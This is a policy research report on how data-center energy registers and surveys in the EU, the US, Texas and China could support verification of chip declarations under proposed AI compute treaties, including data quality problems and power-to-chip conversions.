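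The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which must approve federal questionnaires, gave the survey emergency clearance in January 2024. This let EIA begin without the usual public comment period, and EIA told miners they had to answer. The form covered electricity use and details of the machines, including their number and their combined hash rate, which is the number of calculations they try per second. These two figures correspond to the chip count and total FLOP/s of an AI data center.

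The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in a federal court in Texas. On 23 February the judge issued a temporary restraining order because he thought the plaintiffs were likely to show that EIA had no emergency to justify skipping the usual process. The agency settled within about a week, agreeing to end the emergency survey, destroy the answers it had received, and seek public comment before trying again.

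EIA lost because it had probably skipped a required step, not because the court ruled that the government lacked the power to ask about computing hardware. A treaty that gave governments a short deadline for their first declaration would tempt them to do the same. MIRI's draft allows 120 days. The normal American procedure includes a 60-day comment period, followed by a second round of comment and review by OMB, so an agency that began only when the treaty entered into force would have trouble meeting that deadline. Congress could shorten the procedure.

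### The 2026 pilots and the planned survey

EIA has moved more cautiously with data centers. On 25 March 2026, it launched three voluntary pilot studies (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area, and asked each about at least one site. EIA sent a web questionnaire to the companies in Texas and Washington state and interviewed those in the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area in person. Because a company with ten data centers in Texas could meet the request by describing one of them, the pilots can test survey questions but can't provide an inventory.

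On the same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley urged the agency in a letter to require yearly reports (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Administrator Tristan Abbey replied on 9 April. His letter (EIA, 2026) lists questions about electricity use, on-site generation, the type of data center, year of construction, floor area, PUE and "server metrics". It does not specify whether the server metrics include AI chips. To save respondents time, EIA asked each company only some of the questions, depending on where its site was.

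Abbey called the pilots a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey. He planned to run a second round in at least three more states and complete both rounds by 30 September. On 27 November EIA published its proposal for the national survey, Form EIA-872. The survey would cover every data center with an IT design capacity of at least one megawatt, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects 1,400 responses a year and plans to begin in 2027 with data for 2026. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

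Despite Abbey's letter, the notice does not specify whether companies would have to answer. It also does not list the questions. EIA estimates that the 1,400 responses would take 12,200 hours in total, or 8.7 hours each. That is enough time for a few questions about AI chips, but a large cloud company could hardly compile serial numbers for tens of thousands of chips in that time.

The American survey's threshold is based on design capacity, while the EU's is based on installed IT power. A hall built for one megawatt but holding only 400 kilowatts of equipment falls under the American survey but below the EU threshold. A full 900-kilowatt hall meets the EU threshold but falls outside the American survey. Adding American and European totals would therefore mix different groups of sites. A site at the American threshold of one megawatt could power about 1,400 H100s.

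The US reporting unit may suit large AI clusters better than the EU's, which requires a separate filing for each data center. The EIA's definition includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that relays a legal analysis. A cluster that spans several such buildings could therefore appear in one report. Shared cooling does not prove that chips are in the same network, but it is better evidence than the EU's separate filings.

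EIA would publish only totals, under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. The government would have a list of 1,400 American data centers, but the officials who prepare a treaty declaration might not have access to it.

### Utility reports and the Texas audit

A second federal source may follow. Mother Jones reported in *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) that the House of Representatives passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176 in December 2026, and that it awaited President Trump's signature. Utilities would have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet cited in Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026). 商傳媒 reports that the act has EIA change Form 861, its existing report for utilities, to cover computing loads.

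This would give the United States statistics similar to Ireland's. Utilities would have to identify which of their customers are data centers, but they often know a large customer well because they have to build its connection. EIA could then compare the purchases data centers report on Form EIA-872 with the sales utilities report.

商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a large-load registry, including in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. The registry would include the largest AI clusters along with other large electricity users, such as large factories.

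Texas has obtained answers to more intrusive questions. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data-center projects and stopped new approvals for large projects until the audit was complete. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent a survey of more than 250 questions, including a section on ownership and controlling interests, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). The survey covered 247 projects that had requested at least 75 megawatts and 214 that had requested between 25 and 75. Respondents had to attest that their answers were accurate.

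KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that the survey drew answers from 95 percent of the projects. Texas developers had failed to respond to earlier state surveys about water. The pause on approvals probably explains much of the difference, since a developer who needs a grid connection has a strong reason to answer. A government that is party to the treaty could use the same leverage by making a grid connection conditional on a chip inventory.

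ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential and later asked for permission to release some of them. By 3 December, the developers of only six projects had indicated that they were open to it. ERCOT thought developers might object to revealing exact locations, so it offered to replace the coordinates with the name of the county. This suggests that companies will give a regulator facts they refuse to give the public. It is harder to predict whether they would accept disclosure to foreign governments, but a confidential declaration would at least avoid the objection they raised in Texas.

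Many of the Texas projects are still plans, so the answers describe intended sites as well as hardware in place. They can therefore help fill in the field on planned changes in a compute declaration, for which most energy registers provide no data. But developers cancel projects, and some may request more power than they will use, so a treaty body that counted every request as future computing capacity would greatly overestimate the total.

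None of these American collections singles out AI. A bill that Representative Don Beyer introduced in June 2026 would require yearly environmental reports from facilities above 50 megawatts that house equipment for training or running AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). It would also count a connected group of facilities together. Operators would have to decide whether their sites contain AI equipment, which the EU form does not require. However, the bill is about environmental effects and had only reached committee.

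### China's totals in FLOP/s

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes national totals of computing power in exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ operations per second). It separately reports "intelligent computing", meaning capacity for AI. An October 2023 government plan set a target of more than 300 exaFLOP/s by 2025, with 35 percent for AI. These figures are closer to what a compute declaration would cover than any energy statistic is.

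The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, has described one method of counting in its white papers on computing power. CAICT adds up the capacity of ordinary and AI servers shipped over the previous six years, then adds supercomputers from published rankings. The six-year window roughly accounts for retired machines. The method requires no survey responses from data centers, but it does not show where the servers are.

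The total depends heavily on what statisticians include. For 2022, CAICT's total was 302 exaFLOP/s, while the ministry's was 180 exaFLOP/s. CAICT includes servers wherever they are, whereas the ministry's series covers data centers, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

The number format matters even more. Officials put China's AI capacity at 90 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2024 and at 788 in June 2025. Chinese companies can't plausibly have installed nearly eight times the existing stock in six months. Most likely, the earlier figure used 32-bit arithmetic and the later one 16-bit, at which AI chips are many times faster. If the later figure is 16-bit, it corresponds to about 800,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty partner who compared the two totals without knowing the formats would see a huge build-up, when most of the increase probably came from the change in format.

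A treaty body could not check such a total by visiting sites, because the published figure does not list sites or chips. It could compare the total with sales and customs records, but it would need to know which servers the statisticians counted and when they assumed old ones went out of use.

The table compares these sources. For Form EIA-872 it gives the proposal of November 2026, and for China it gives CAICT's method.

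| Source | Legal basis | Mandatory? | Threshold | Who answers | Unit of report | Hardware questions | Who sees individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German register | Energy Efficiency Act | Yes | 300 kW connection power; 500 kW IT power under the bill | Operator | Site | No AI chips | Federal government; the public for published entries |
| Dutch reports | National rules under the EU directive | Yes | 500 kW installed IT power | Operator | Site | EU form: server and storage capacity, no AI chips | Dutch government and European Commission; the public for published data |
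| Irish meter statistics | National statistics law | No questionnaire for data centers | No fixed size | Nobody; the CSO uses meter records | Meter | None | CSO |
| Eurostat data-center item | Regulation (EC) No 1099/2008 | Yes, for governments | Governments report a national total | National authorities | Country | None | Eurostat receives only totals |
| EIA pilots, 2026 | Generic OMB clearance | No | Companies that EIA selected | Company | At least one site per company | "Server metrics" | EIA |
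| Form EIA-872 | EIA's survey powers; OMB approval pending | Not specified | 1 MW IT design capacity | Data-center companies | Site or campus | Not yet listed | EIA, under statistical confidentiality |
| EIA cryptocurrency survey, 2024 | EIA's survey powers, with emergency clearance | Yes, until the court order | Miners that EIA identified | Mining company | Mining site | Number of machines and hash rate | EIA, which agreed to destroy them |
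| Texas audit | Governor's directive | Yes; penalties case by case | 25 MW requested from the grid | Developer | Project | Mainly energy, water, cooling and ownership | State authorities; the public where the developer agrees |
| Chinese computing totals | Research estimate | No questionnaire for data centers | None | Nobody; CAICT uses shipments and rankings | Server type | Number and speed of servers | No individual answers |

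## How complete and accurate the reports are

European operators filed for the first time in 2024, with figures for 2023. The consulting firm EY, the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Borderstep Institute examined the filings for the European Commission. Their results appeared in July 2025 in the Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU*. By 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline, 770 data centers had filed. The assessors estimated that the EU had 2,199, which gives a response rate of 35 percent.

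### Response by country

The rate varied widely among member states. The last column gives the number of filings that left out installed IT power, calculated from the assessors' size classes.

| Country | Estimated data centers | Filed | Share | Filed without installed power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 14 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 9 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 31 |
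| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 6 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 0 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 1 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 3 |
| Whole EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 72 |

The assessors had no filings for Cyprus, Czechia, Romania, Slovakia or Slovenia. Estonia supplied only ranges for three sites, which the assessors could not use.

The 35 percent reporting rate is a rough guide to compliance at best. The assessors based their estimate of 2,199 data centers mainly on Data Center Map, a commercial directory in which operators list themselves voluntarily. The directory leaves out some sites and includes others below 500 kilowatts, most of which have no duty to file. At least 101 of the 770 filers were also below that threshold. No government could tell the assessors how many data centers operated in its country.

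Germany shows how much the reporting rate depends on the estimated number of sites that must report. Its 335 filings amount to 73 percent of the 456 sites the assessors estimated, but only about a third of the 1,000 sites that must report under the lower German threshold, according to another estimate. Even if every required site reported, the data would have gaps, because the directive exempts data centers that work exclusively for defence and civil protection.

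For the 2025 round, the most detailed results come from the Netherlands, which publishes its filings. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), an analysis by a company that certifies data centers, counted 104 Dutch sites, 24 more than in the previous year's published data. Estimates of the Dutch total ranged from 184 to 289. Across the EU, Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) concluded that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round. That analysis appeared in September 2026, four months after the deadline for the third round. The German register published in August 2026 has 485 entries, which suggests that participation remains far from complete.

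### Missing and impossible values

In the first round, operators most often left out facts that matter little for computing. About 27 percent gave no valid waste-heat temperature, 22 percent gave no figure for energy from backup generators, and 18 percent gave no cooling degree days. The more useful fields were more complete, with 6 percent missing for installed power, 3 percent for total energy, and 4 percent for IT energy.

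However, these percentages are simple averages of the national rates, so Malta's single filing counts as much as Germany's 335. They also leave out the Netherlands. When each site is weighted equally, more than 9 percent of filings (72 of 770) lacked installed power, although reporting it was mandatory.

Some of the values operators did enter are impossible. For about 3 percent of sites, operators reported more kilowatts of installed power than kilowatt-hours of yearly consumption, which would mean the equipment used less energy in a year than it would in an hour at full power. For about 1 percent, they reported more energy for IT equipment than for the whole site.

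Most of these are probably unit mistakes, which can ruin a total. If the operator of a two-megawatt site enters its power in watts where the form expects kilowatts, the site adds two gigawatts to the national sum, as much as the German government estimates for the whole country. Something similar probably happened in the first round. The published average for installed power is 17,075 kilowatts, while the median is 1,287. Running at that average power, equipment would have used the average yearly IT energy in about 38 days.

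The assessors also calculated full-load hours, the time a site would need at full power to use its yearly energy. They flagged 183 sites on this test, typically because the result was below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year. They concluded that roughly 77 percent of filings were reliable overall and that 151 sites were doubtful. The figure of 151 cannot be right if 183 sites failed one of the tests, so the share of reliable filings is uncertain.

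Some extreme values are accurate. A new data center may have a very high PUE in its first months because it is cooling nearly empty halls and charging its batteries. Deleting every extreme value would remove some accurate reports on new sites, which a treaty body would most want to know about.

The assessors had few ways to tell such cases apart. To protect companies, the Commission gave the assessors anonymous data that showed each site's location only by country. They could compare a site's figures with each other, but could not look at the building or ask for the electricity bill.

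### Why the reports have gaps

National governments caused the first delays. According to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, operators had to file by 15 September 2024 even if their country had not yet written the directive into national law. But most governments had not set up a way to receive the reports. Dietrich (2024), in *EED reporting limps out of the gate*, wrote that the Commission and the member states were not enforcing the deadlines, except in Germany and the Netherlands, which already had national rules. Both were among the three countries with the highest response rates.

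Operators also lacked the reference numbers they needed to file. A company had to get one for itself and one for each data center from the national coordinator, and the Commission told companies to wait until they had them. A company with sites in four countries had to deal with four coordinators. The tool for uploading many reports at once was due in mid-October, a month after the deadline. Governments had no complete list of operators, so they could not remind every company that had failed to apply.

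Missing meters are a smaller part of the explanation. Operators were allowed to omit energy figures in the first round, but few outside the Netherlands did so. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that older and smaller sites have the most trouble with measurement. These sites are unlikely to house a large AI cluster.

Colocation is a more serious obstacle for a compute declaration. Colocation sites made up 54 percent of the filers, and their operators often do not know what their customers' servers can do. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, one of the assessors, told the press that this mainly affects IT data and that operators can more easily supply electricity and water figures.

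Attempts to collect server data from customers went badly. According to the Uptime Institute, the colocation company Equinix advised its customers to report transactions per second per watt, which measures efficiency, although the form asks for capacity. Another operator considered sending all its customers a general letter in the hope that nobody would reply. The assessors also suspected that the form's measure could not capture the performance of servers with GPUs, which would make it poorly suited to AI. Uptime Institute (2025) added that the database was not properly structured to receive server-capacity data, and thought that a simple measure in teraFLOP/s (10¹² operations per second) could be developed quickly. Operators would have the same difficulty collecting information about their customers' chips.

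The remaining cause is confidentiality. In *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, the law firm DLA Piper calls it the most notable problem with the reporting rules. The clearest example is the Netherlands.

### Withheld figures in the Netherlands

A Dutch decree in the Staatsblad (2024), the official gazette, requires operators to publish each site's name, installed power, floor area and energy use. Unlike the EU form, it also requires an address, a land-registry reference or coordinates. Outsiders can therefore look up a building and see which fields its operator left blank.

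In the 2025 data, 27 percent of the Dutch sites reported neither total nor IT energy use, and these sites had 48 percent of the reported floor space. On average, they were about two and a half times as large as the other sites. An analyst who assumed that they used as much energy per site as the others would multiply the reported energy by 1/0.73, or 1.37. Scaling by floor space instead gives 1/0.52, or 1.92, which is 40 percent higher. Even that could be too low if the larger sites have more equipment per square metre.

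On 1 January 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that Google and Microsoft were hiding the energy use of their very large "hyperscale" data centers from the Dutch government. Members of parliament asked the responsible minister about the companies' sites in Eemshaven and near Middenmeer. She replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026) that the companies had supplied what the government asked for. The official website and the forms had told operators that they could leave out confidential business data.

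Those instructions were wrong under the 2024 regulation, which keeps confidential data from the public but still requires operators to file it. Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Beantwoording Kamervragen* (2026), an internal memo to the minister, admits that officials could have corrected the instructions in 2025 but mistakenly thought they had to change national law first. The memo also notes that the Commission had not asked for more information, and the government decided not to demand the missing figures afterwards.

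From 2026, Dutch operators must file everything and mark what is confidential. An empty form counts as a failure to report. The government will then send a warning letter with a new deadline. If the operator misses it, the government will announce an order backed by penalty payments.

### Missing sites and missing power

A small server hall and a huge AI cluster count equally in the response rate. Suppose a country has one data center of 100 megawatts and 200 data centers of 600 kilowatts each, for a total of 220 megawatts. If only the large one fails to file, the register covers 99.5 percent of the sites but 55 percent of the power. If 100 of the small ones fail to file, it covers about half of the sites but 73 percent of the power.

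For a treaty about large clusters, coverage by power matters far more than coverage by number. The missing 100-megawatt site could power about 143,000 H100s, more than the threshold of the proposed American rule. The hundred small sites have 60 megawatts in total, and each could power at most about 860 H100s. But under a treaty with MIRI's limit of sixteen chips, any one of the small sites could hide a stock fifty times the limit, so coverage by number would matter too.

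The EU's coverage was 35 percent by number of data centers but probably lower by energy. The average filing showed 19.8 gigawatt-hours for 2023. If that is a plain average over the roughly 757 sites with usable totals, those sites consumed a total of about 15 terawatt-hours. The European Commission (2025) puts data-center consumption in 2024 at 70 terawatt-hours, so the filings would account for about a fifth. The comparison is crude because the years differ, the 70 terawatt-hours probably include small sites, and the filings contain errors.

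The missing sites probably differ from the rest. Large cloud companies have more commercial secrets to protect, and military sites are exempt. The assessors also suspected that small sites that filed voluntarily were unusually efficient. A state or company that wanted to conceal a cluster would add further bias by choosing which site to omit.

### Whether the scheme can be repaired

A pessimist can make a strong case from this record that self-reporting is a poor foundation for compute declarations. Reporting was a legal duty and covered fairly harmless matters such as energy and water, yet the estimated response rate was only about a third. The Green Web Foundation, in *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*, knew of no consequences for operators that did not report. Hardly any operators had a reason to cheat, whereas under a treaty a company or a state would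 have much more to gain from concealment.

The opposing case is that the first rounds tested an unfinished system. Operators could not file without reference numbers, and the Dutch companies followed official instructions. The Commission's software had no automatic checks. At a workshop the assessors held in March 2025, 75 percent of the 71 respondents found the reporting difficult or fairly difficult. Hinterholzer regards the first round as a starting point and expects better participation and data later. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) calls performance standards premature and asks for a phased approach based on evidence. The high response to the Texas audit suggests that firm enforcement could raise the European rate considerably.

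The second reading explains most of the gaps better, but it does not resolve the worry about cheating. The planned fixes would mainly catch honest mistakes. The assessors recommended plausibility checks that compare the figures as the operator enters them. The software would reject impossible values and ask the operator to confirm unusual ones. The second report for the Commission, *Assessment of Next Steps to Promote the Energy Performance and Sustainability* (Hinterholzer, Hintemann and colleagues), also proposes improvements to data quality.

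The colocation data center in the earlier example has 6,000 kilowatts of equipment and uses 52 gigawatt-hours of energy, 40 of them for IT. It has 6,667 full-load hours, calculated from its IT energy, and a PUE of 1.3. If the operator enters the power in watts by mistake, the full-load hours fall to 6.7 and the software raises an alarm. But if the operator deliberately halves all three figures, both ratios stay the same and the false report passes. Power per square meter would also halve, but the assessors accept anything from 0.02 to 200 kilowatts, so that test would not catch the false report either.

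A false filing whose figures agree with each other can be detected only by comparing it with an outside record. National coordinators are responsible for data quality and could use grid operators' meter readings where the law allows it. An auditor could inspect the site's own meters. Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres* reports that experts are calling for stronger auditing, but the EU scheme does not yet require it.

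The rating regulation of September 2026 would strengthen the incentive to report if it takes effect, because customers and lenders could notice when a data center has no public label. Governments will also have to confirm that their country's reporting is complete, but they can hardly know this without an independent list of sites. The stricter rule for measuring IT energy at the racks may cause new gaps at first, especially in older buildings that lack the necessary meters.

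According to Linklaters, partial auditing is still only an option for the 2028 review. Until the EU adopts it, a state that based its declaration on these filings would pass on figures that in most cases only the operator had checked.

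## What reported power reveals about AI chips

Even an accurate energy filing gives a treaty body a site's power and energy use, not its number of chips. Officials could use the site's installed IT power to estimate the most chips it can support, or use the number of chips a state declares to estimate how much energy the site should use. Both calculations are short, but the results depend heavily on the hardware the analyst assumes.

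### From power to chips

Installed IT power includes everything in a server: the AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. NVIDIA's guide to the DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, gives a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts. That is 1.275 kilowatts per chip, but each H100 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* gives a typical draw of 5.6 kilowatts for the board that carries the eight chips, so the rest of the server can account for more than 4 kilowatts.

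The upper bound is therefore:

maximum number of chips = installed IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server

A site at the EU threshold of 500 kilowatts could run at most 392 H100s, in 49 servers, if each chip's share of its server's power is 1.275 kilowatts. Dividing by the chip's own 700 watts gives a much looser upper bound of 714. A working cluster would have fewer than 392 because its switches and storage also count toward the 500 kilowatts. MIRI's proposed limit is sixteen chips. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and need 20.4 kilowatts, so the EU threshold is about 25 times the power needed to reach MIRI's limit.

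The same division gives 134 to 196 H100s at the German threshold and 784 at the one-megawatt threshold of the planned American survey. On the draft EU label, the colocation data center in the earlier example would be in the 2 to 10 megawatt class, so it could hold at most about 7,800 H100s. The 6,000 kilowatts reported in the confidential filing lower that maximum to about 4,700. The minimum is zero in both cases, since all the equipment could be ordinary servers.

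The EU's averaging rule can make the upper bound on a site's chips too low. The site that adds 6,000 kilowatts of AI servers in October reports only 3,500 kilowatts for the year. An analyst who divides that figure by 1.275 concludes that the site has at most 2,745 H100s, but the new servers alone could contain 4,700. The rated IT load, which some operators report instead, is safer in this respect because it does not depend on when the servers arrived.

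### Newer chips need less power

An upper bound on computing speed is valid only if the analyst assumes the most efficient hardware the operator could have bought. The H100 dates from 2022, and later systems perform far more operations per kilowatt.

The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips that work as a unit. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives its power as 120 kilowatts and its speed as 1,440 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second). That speed is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips certain zeros and doubles the advertised speed. An analyst cannot compare it directly with the H100's 8-bit speed. With 8-bit numbers, the rack runs half as fast, at 720 petaFLOP/s. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100 at 3.96 petaFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and sparsity, so the rack is about as fast as 182 H100s.

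Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is ramping into full production, according to NVIDIA. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* lists 72 chips, a 4-bit training speed of 2,500 petaFLOP/s and a power draw of 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on the operating mode. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi, gives about the same range but doesn't give an upper limit. If the 8-bit speed is again half the 4-bit speed, and neither figure assumes sparsity, the rack equals roughly 630 H100s. Its advantage over the H100 is probably smaller with 16-bit numbers.

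The table shows how many complete systems fit into 500 kilowatts.

| System | Power | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Systems in 500 kW | Chips in 500 kW | H100-equivalents in 500 kW | Multiple of MIRI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 server | 10.2 kW | 8 | 8 | 49 | 392 | 392 | 24.5 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 120 kW | 72 | 182 | 4 | 288 | 728 | 45.5 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 190–230 kW | 72 | about 630 | 2 | 144 | about 1,260 | about 79 |

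With each new generation, the same amount of power runs fewer chips but provides more computing speed. One Vera Rubin rack has about 40 times the computing speed that MIRI's draft would allow outside declared facilities, yet running it would take less than half the power that triggers a filing in the EU. A fixed threshold in kilowatts therefore allows more computing each time a more efficient chip comes out.

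The increase in leniency depends on how performance is measured. TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge* reports that NVIDIA claims ten times the performance per watt of the previous system. The figures above imply only about a twofold gain in 8-bit speed per kilowatt. NVIDIA is presumably measuring finished work, such as the amount of text a model generates, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips. A treaty body would have to choose one measure and update its conversion values at least yearly.

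### Treaty limits in kilowatts

Other proposals set higher limits than MIRI's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Three of them limit computing speed: MIRI's, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last two would each require owners to have a licence above one limit and prohibit anyone from exceeding a second, higher limit.

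The next table converts these limits into H100s at their 16-bit speed and then into power at 1.275 kilowatts per chip.

| Limit | H100s | Power | Compared with 500 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, monitoring | 16 | 20 kW | 25 times lower |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence: 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | 129 kW | 4 times lower |
| Aguirre, licence: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,010 | 1.3 MW | 2.6 times higher |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban: 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,100 | 12.9 MW | 26 times higher |
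| Aguirre, ban, and the proposed American reporting rule: 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 129 MW | 258 times higher |

With H100s, then, a single site large enough to need a licence under Aguirre's proposal would also have to file in the EU. The margin is thin, however, because GB200 racks need about 670 kilowatts to reach the same speed. If the treaty did not fix a number format, one Vera Rubin rack using at most about 230 kilowatts would exceed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The margin for the two bans is wide enough to last through several generations of chips, provided the owner keeps the cluster at one site.

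### From chips to energy

A state's declaration gives the number of chips, and an analyst can calculate the energy they should use:

yearly energy = chips × power per chip × load factor × 8,760 hours

Suppose a state declares 10,000 H100s at one site, and the operator's energy filing shows 110 gigawatt-hours for the year. If each chip draws at most 1.275 kilowatts and the load factor (the average draw as a share of the maximum) is 70 percent, the declared chips would use 10,000 × 1.275 × 0.7 × 8,760 kilowatt-hours, or about 78 gigawatt-hours a year.

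The discrepancy may come from a mix-up between two fields. If 110 gigawatt-hours is the total for the whole site and the PUE is 1.4, the computers used about 79, and nothing needs explaining. If the figure covers only IT equipment, about 32 gigawatt-hours remain, and several explanations would produce exactly that amount:

- about 4,000 undeclared H100s at the same load
- ordinary servers, storage and network equipment with an average draw of 3.6 megawatts
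- the declared 10,000 chips at a load factor of 98 percent

Installed IT power would test the last explanation. The declared servers have a combined rating of 12.75 megawatts regardless of load, whereas 4,000 more H100s would raise it to about 17.9 megawatts. A load of 98 percent is also hard to believe over a whole year, because it leaves the equivalent of less than a week for repairs and gaps between jobs. Hourly meter readings would show whether the draw stayed near the maximum.

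Ordinary servers are harder to rule out because they also raise installed power. Meters on individual racks would help with newer systems. According to TechRadar, many data centers can support at most 60 kilowatts per rack, so a row of racks at 120 kilowatts each almost certainly contains AI hardware. But an owner of H100 servers could put one in each rack, where its 10 kilowatts would attract little attention. Officials would need purchase records, statements from the site's customers or an inspection to establish which kind of server the site has.

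The assumed load factor matters at least as much as the hardware. If officials know only that the load is between 50 and 90 percent, 10,000 H100s could use from 56 to 101 gigawatt-hours. An operator running 15,000 chips at 60 percent would also use 101 gigawatt-hours, so it could declare 10,000 chips at 90 percent and hide the other 5,000, which is more than 300 times MIRI's limit.

Industry averages do little to narrow the range. The consulting firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that data centers worldwide will consume 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, with a power demand of 132 gigawatts. If 132 gigawatts is the peak, the average load is about 49 percent of that peak. However, this average includes ordinary servers and cooling, and AI clusters may run at a much higher load.

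Estimates of world data-center consumption have the same problem. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) compares the International Energy Agency's estimate for 2025, 485 terawatt-hours, with S&P Global's, 788 terawatt-hours. S&P Global starts from installed capacity and assumes how much of it is in use. It also includes cryptocurrency mining, which may explain up to two thirds of the difference, but that would still leave at least 100 terawatt-hours unexplained. If professional analysts disagree this much about the world total, a treaty body should not accuse a state of cheating because one site is 20 percent above the expected value.

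### Why power does not identify AI

AI still uses less than half of data-center electricity. Gartner expects data centers to consume 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, with 175 (31 percent) going to AI servers, 195 to conventional servers, and 195 to cooling and other infrastructure. Excluding cooling and other infrastructure, AI's share is 47 percent, which is the fairer comparison for a register that records IT energy separately. Gartner expects AI servers to use more electricity than conventional ones in 2027.

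The IEA, which counts whole sites instead of servers, estimates that AI-focused data centers used 155 of 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 32 percent, including their cooling. By Gartner's figures, AI used 33 percent of server electricity that year, so the two sources roughly agree once cooling is treated the same way.

A world average can't show how many AI chips a single site has. Applying the average of 47 percent to the colocation data center with 6,000 kilowatts gives about 2,200 H100s. The true number could be zero if its customers are banks and online shops, or close to 4,700 if one customer trains models there.

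AI differs from ordinary computing in how its power draw changes from moment to moment. Thousands of chips working on one model calculate together, then pause together to exchange results. In AI data centers, the server load repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A yearly total hides this pattern, and even readings every 15 minutes would average it out.

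With fast enough readings, analysts might learn more than the number of chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that power draw may help show whether a cluster is developing a model or running one for users. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this distinction to be difficult to make if a well-resourced state tries to deceive the inspectors. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record readings from known jobs and compare later readings with those.

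The pattern is also becoming harder to detect from outside the data center, because sudden swings in power endanger the grid and manufacturers are trying to remove them. NVIDIA tested a power supply for its GB300 racks with built-in energy storage, which smooths the draw from the grid. With the older supply, that draw rose and fell with the rack's consumption. A software feature also keeps the chips drawing power when a job stops, then lowers the draw gradually. Technology Magazine's *Nvidia GB300 NVL72 Ensures Consistent Data Centre AI Power* reports that these measures cut peak grid demand by up to 30 percent. The IEA expects data centers to install another 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. A meter at the grid connection may therefore record a nearly flat line even when power use at the rack swings sharply.

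Some data centers may draw almost no power from the grid, so grid statistics such as Ireland's would miss most of their energy use. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf 2026), a presentation for the IEA, counts 47 gigawatts of planned on-site gas power for American data centers, though much of it may never be built. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's full report, puts all on-site projects at 70 gigawatts, of which only 5.6 are under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

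The capacity of a site's power plant is a poor substitute for metered power use. The IEA calculates that a data center without grid backup needs 30 to 70 percent more gas capacity than its demand. An analyst who finds a 170-megawatt gas plant next to such a data center can infer only that demand is between 100 and 131 megawatts, and the 31-megawatt difference would supply more than 20,000 H100s. Grid connections also overstate demand, because data centers often start with a larger connection than they need and fill their halls over several years.

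### Finding sites that never filed

If an owner hides a cluster and files nothing, officials have to find the building by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this search is the first part of an AI agreement to fail as its limits are lowered. Monitoring known chips and new production is still possible when clusters are small, because inspectors can monitor known chips one by one and a few factories make nearly all the new ones. But a smaller hidden cluster gives off weaker signals, and more ordinary buildings resemble it.

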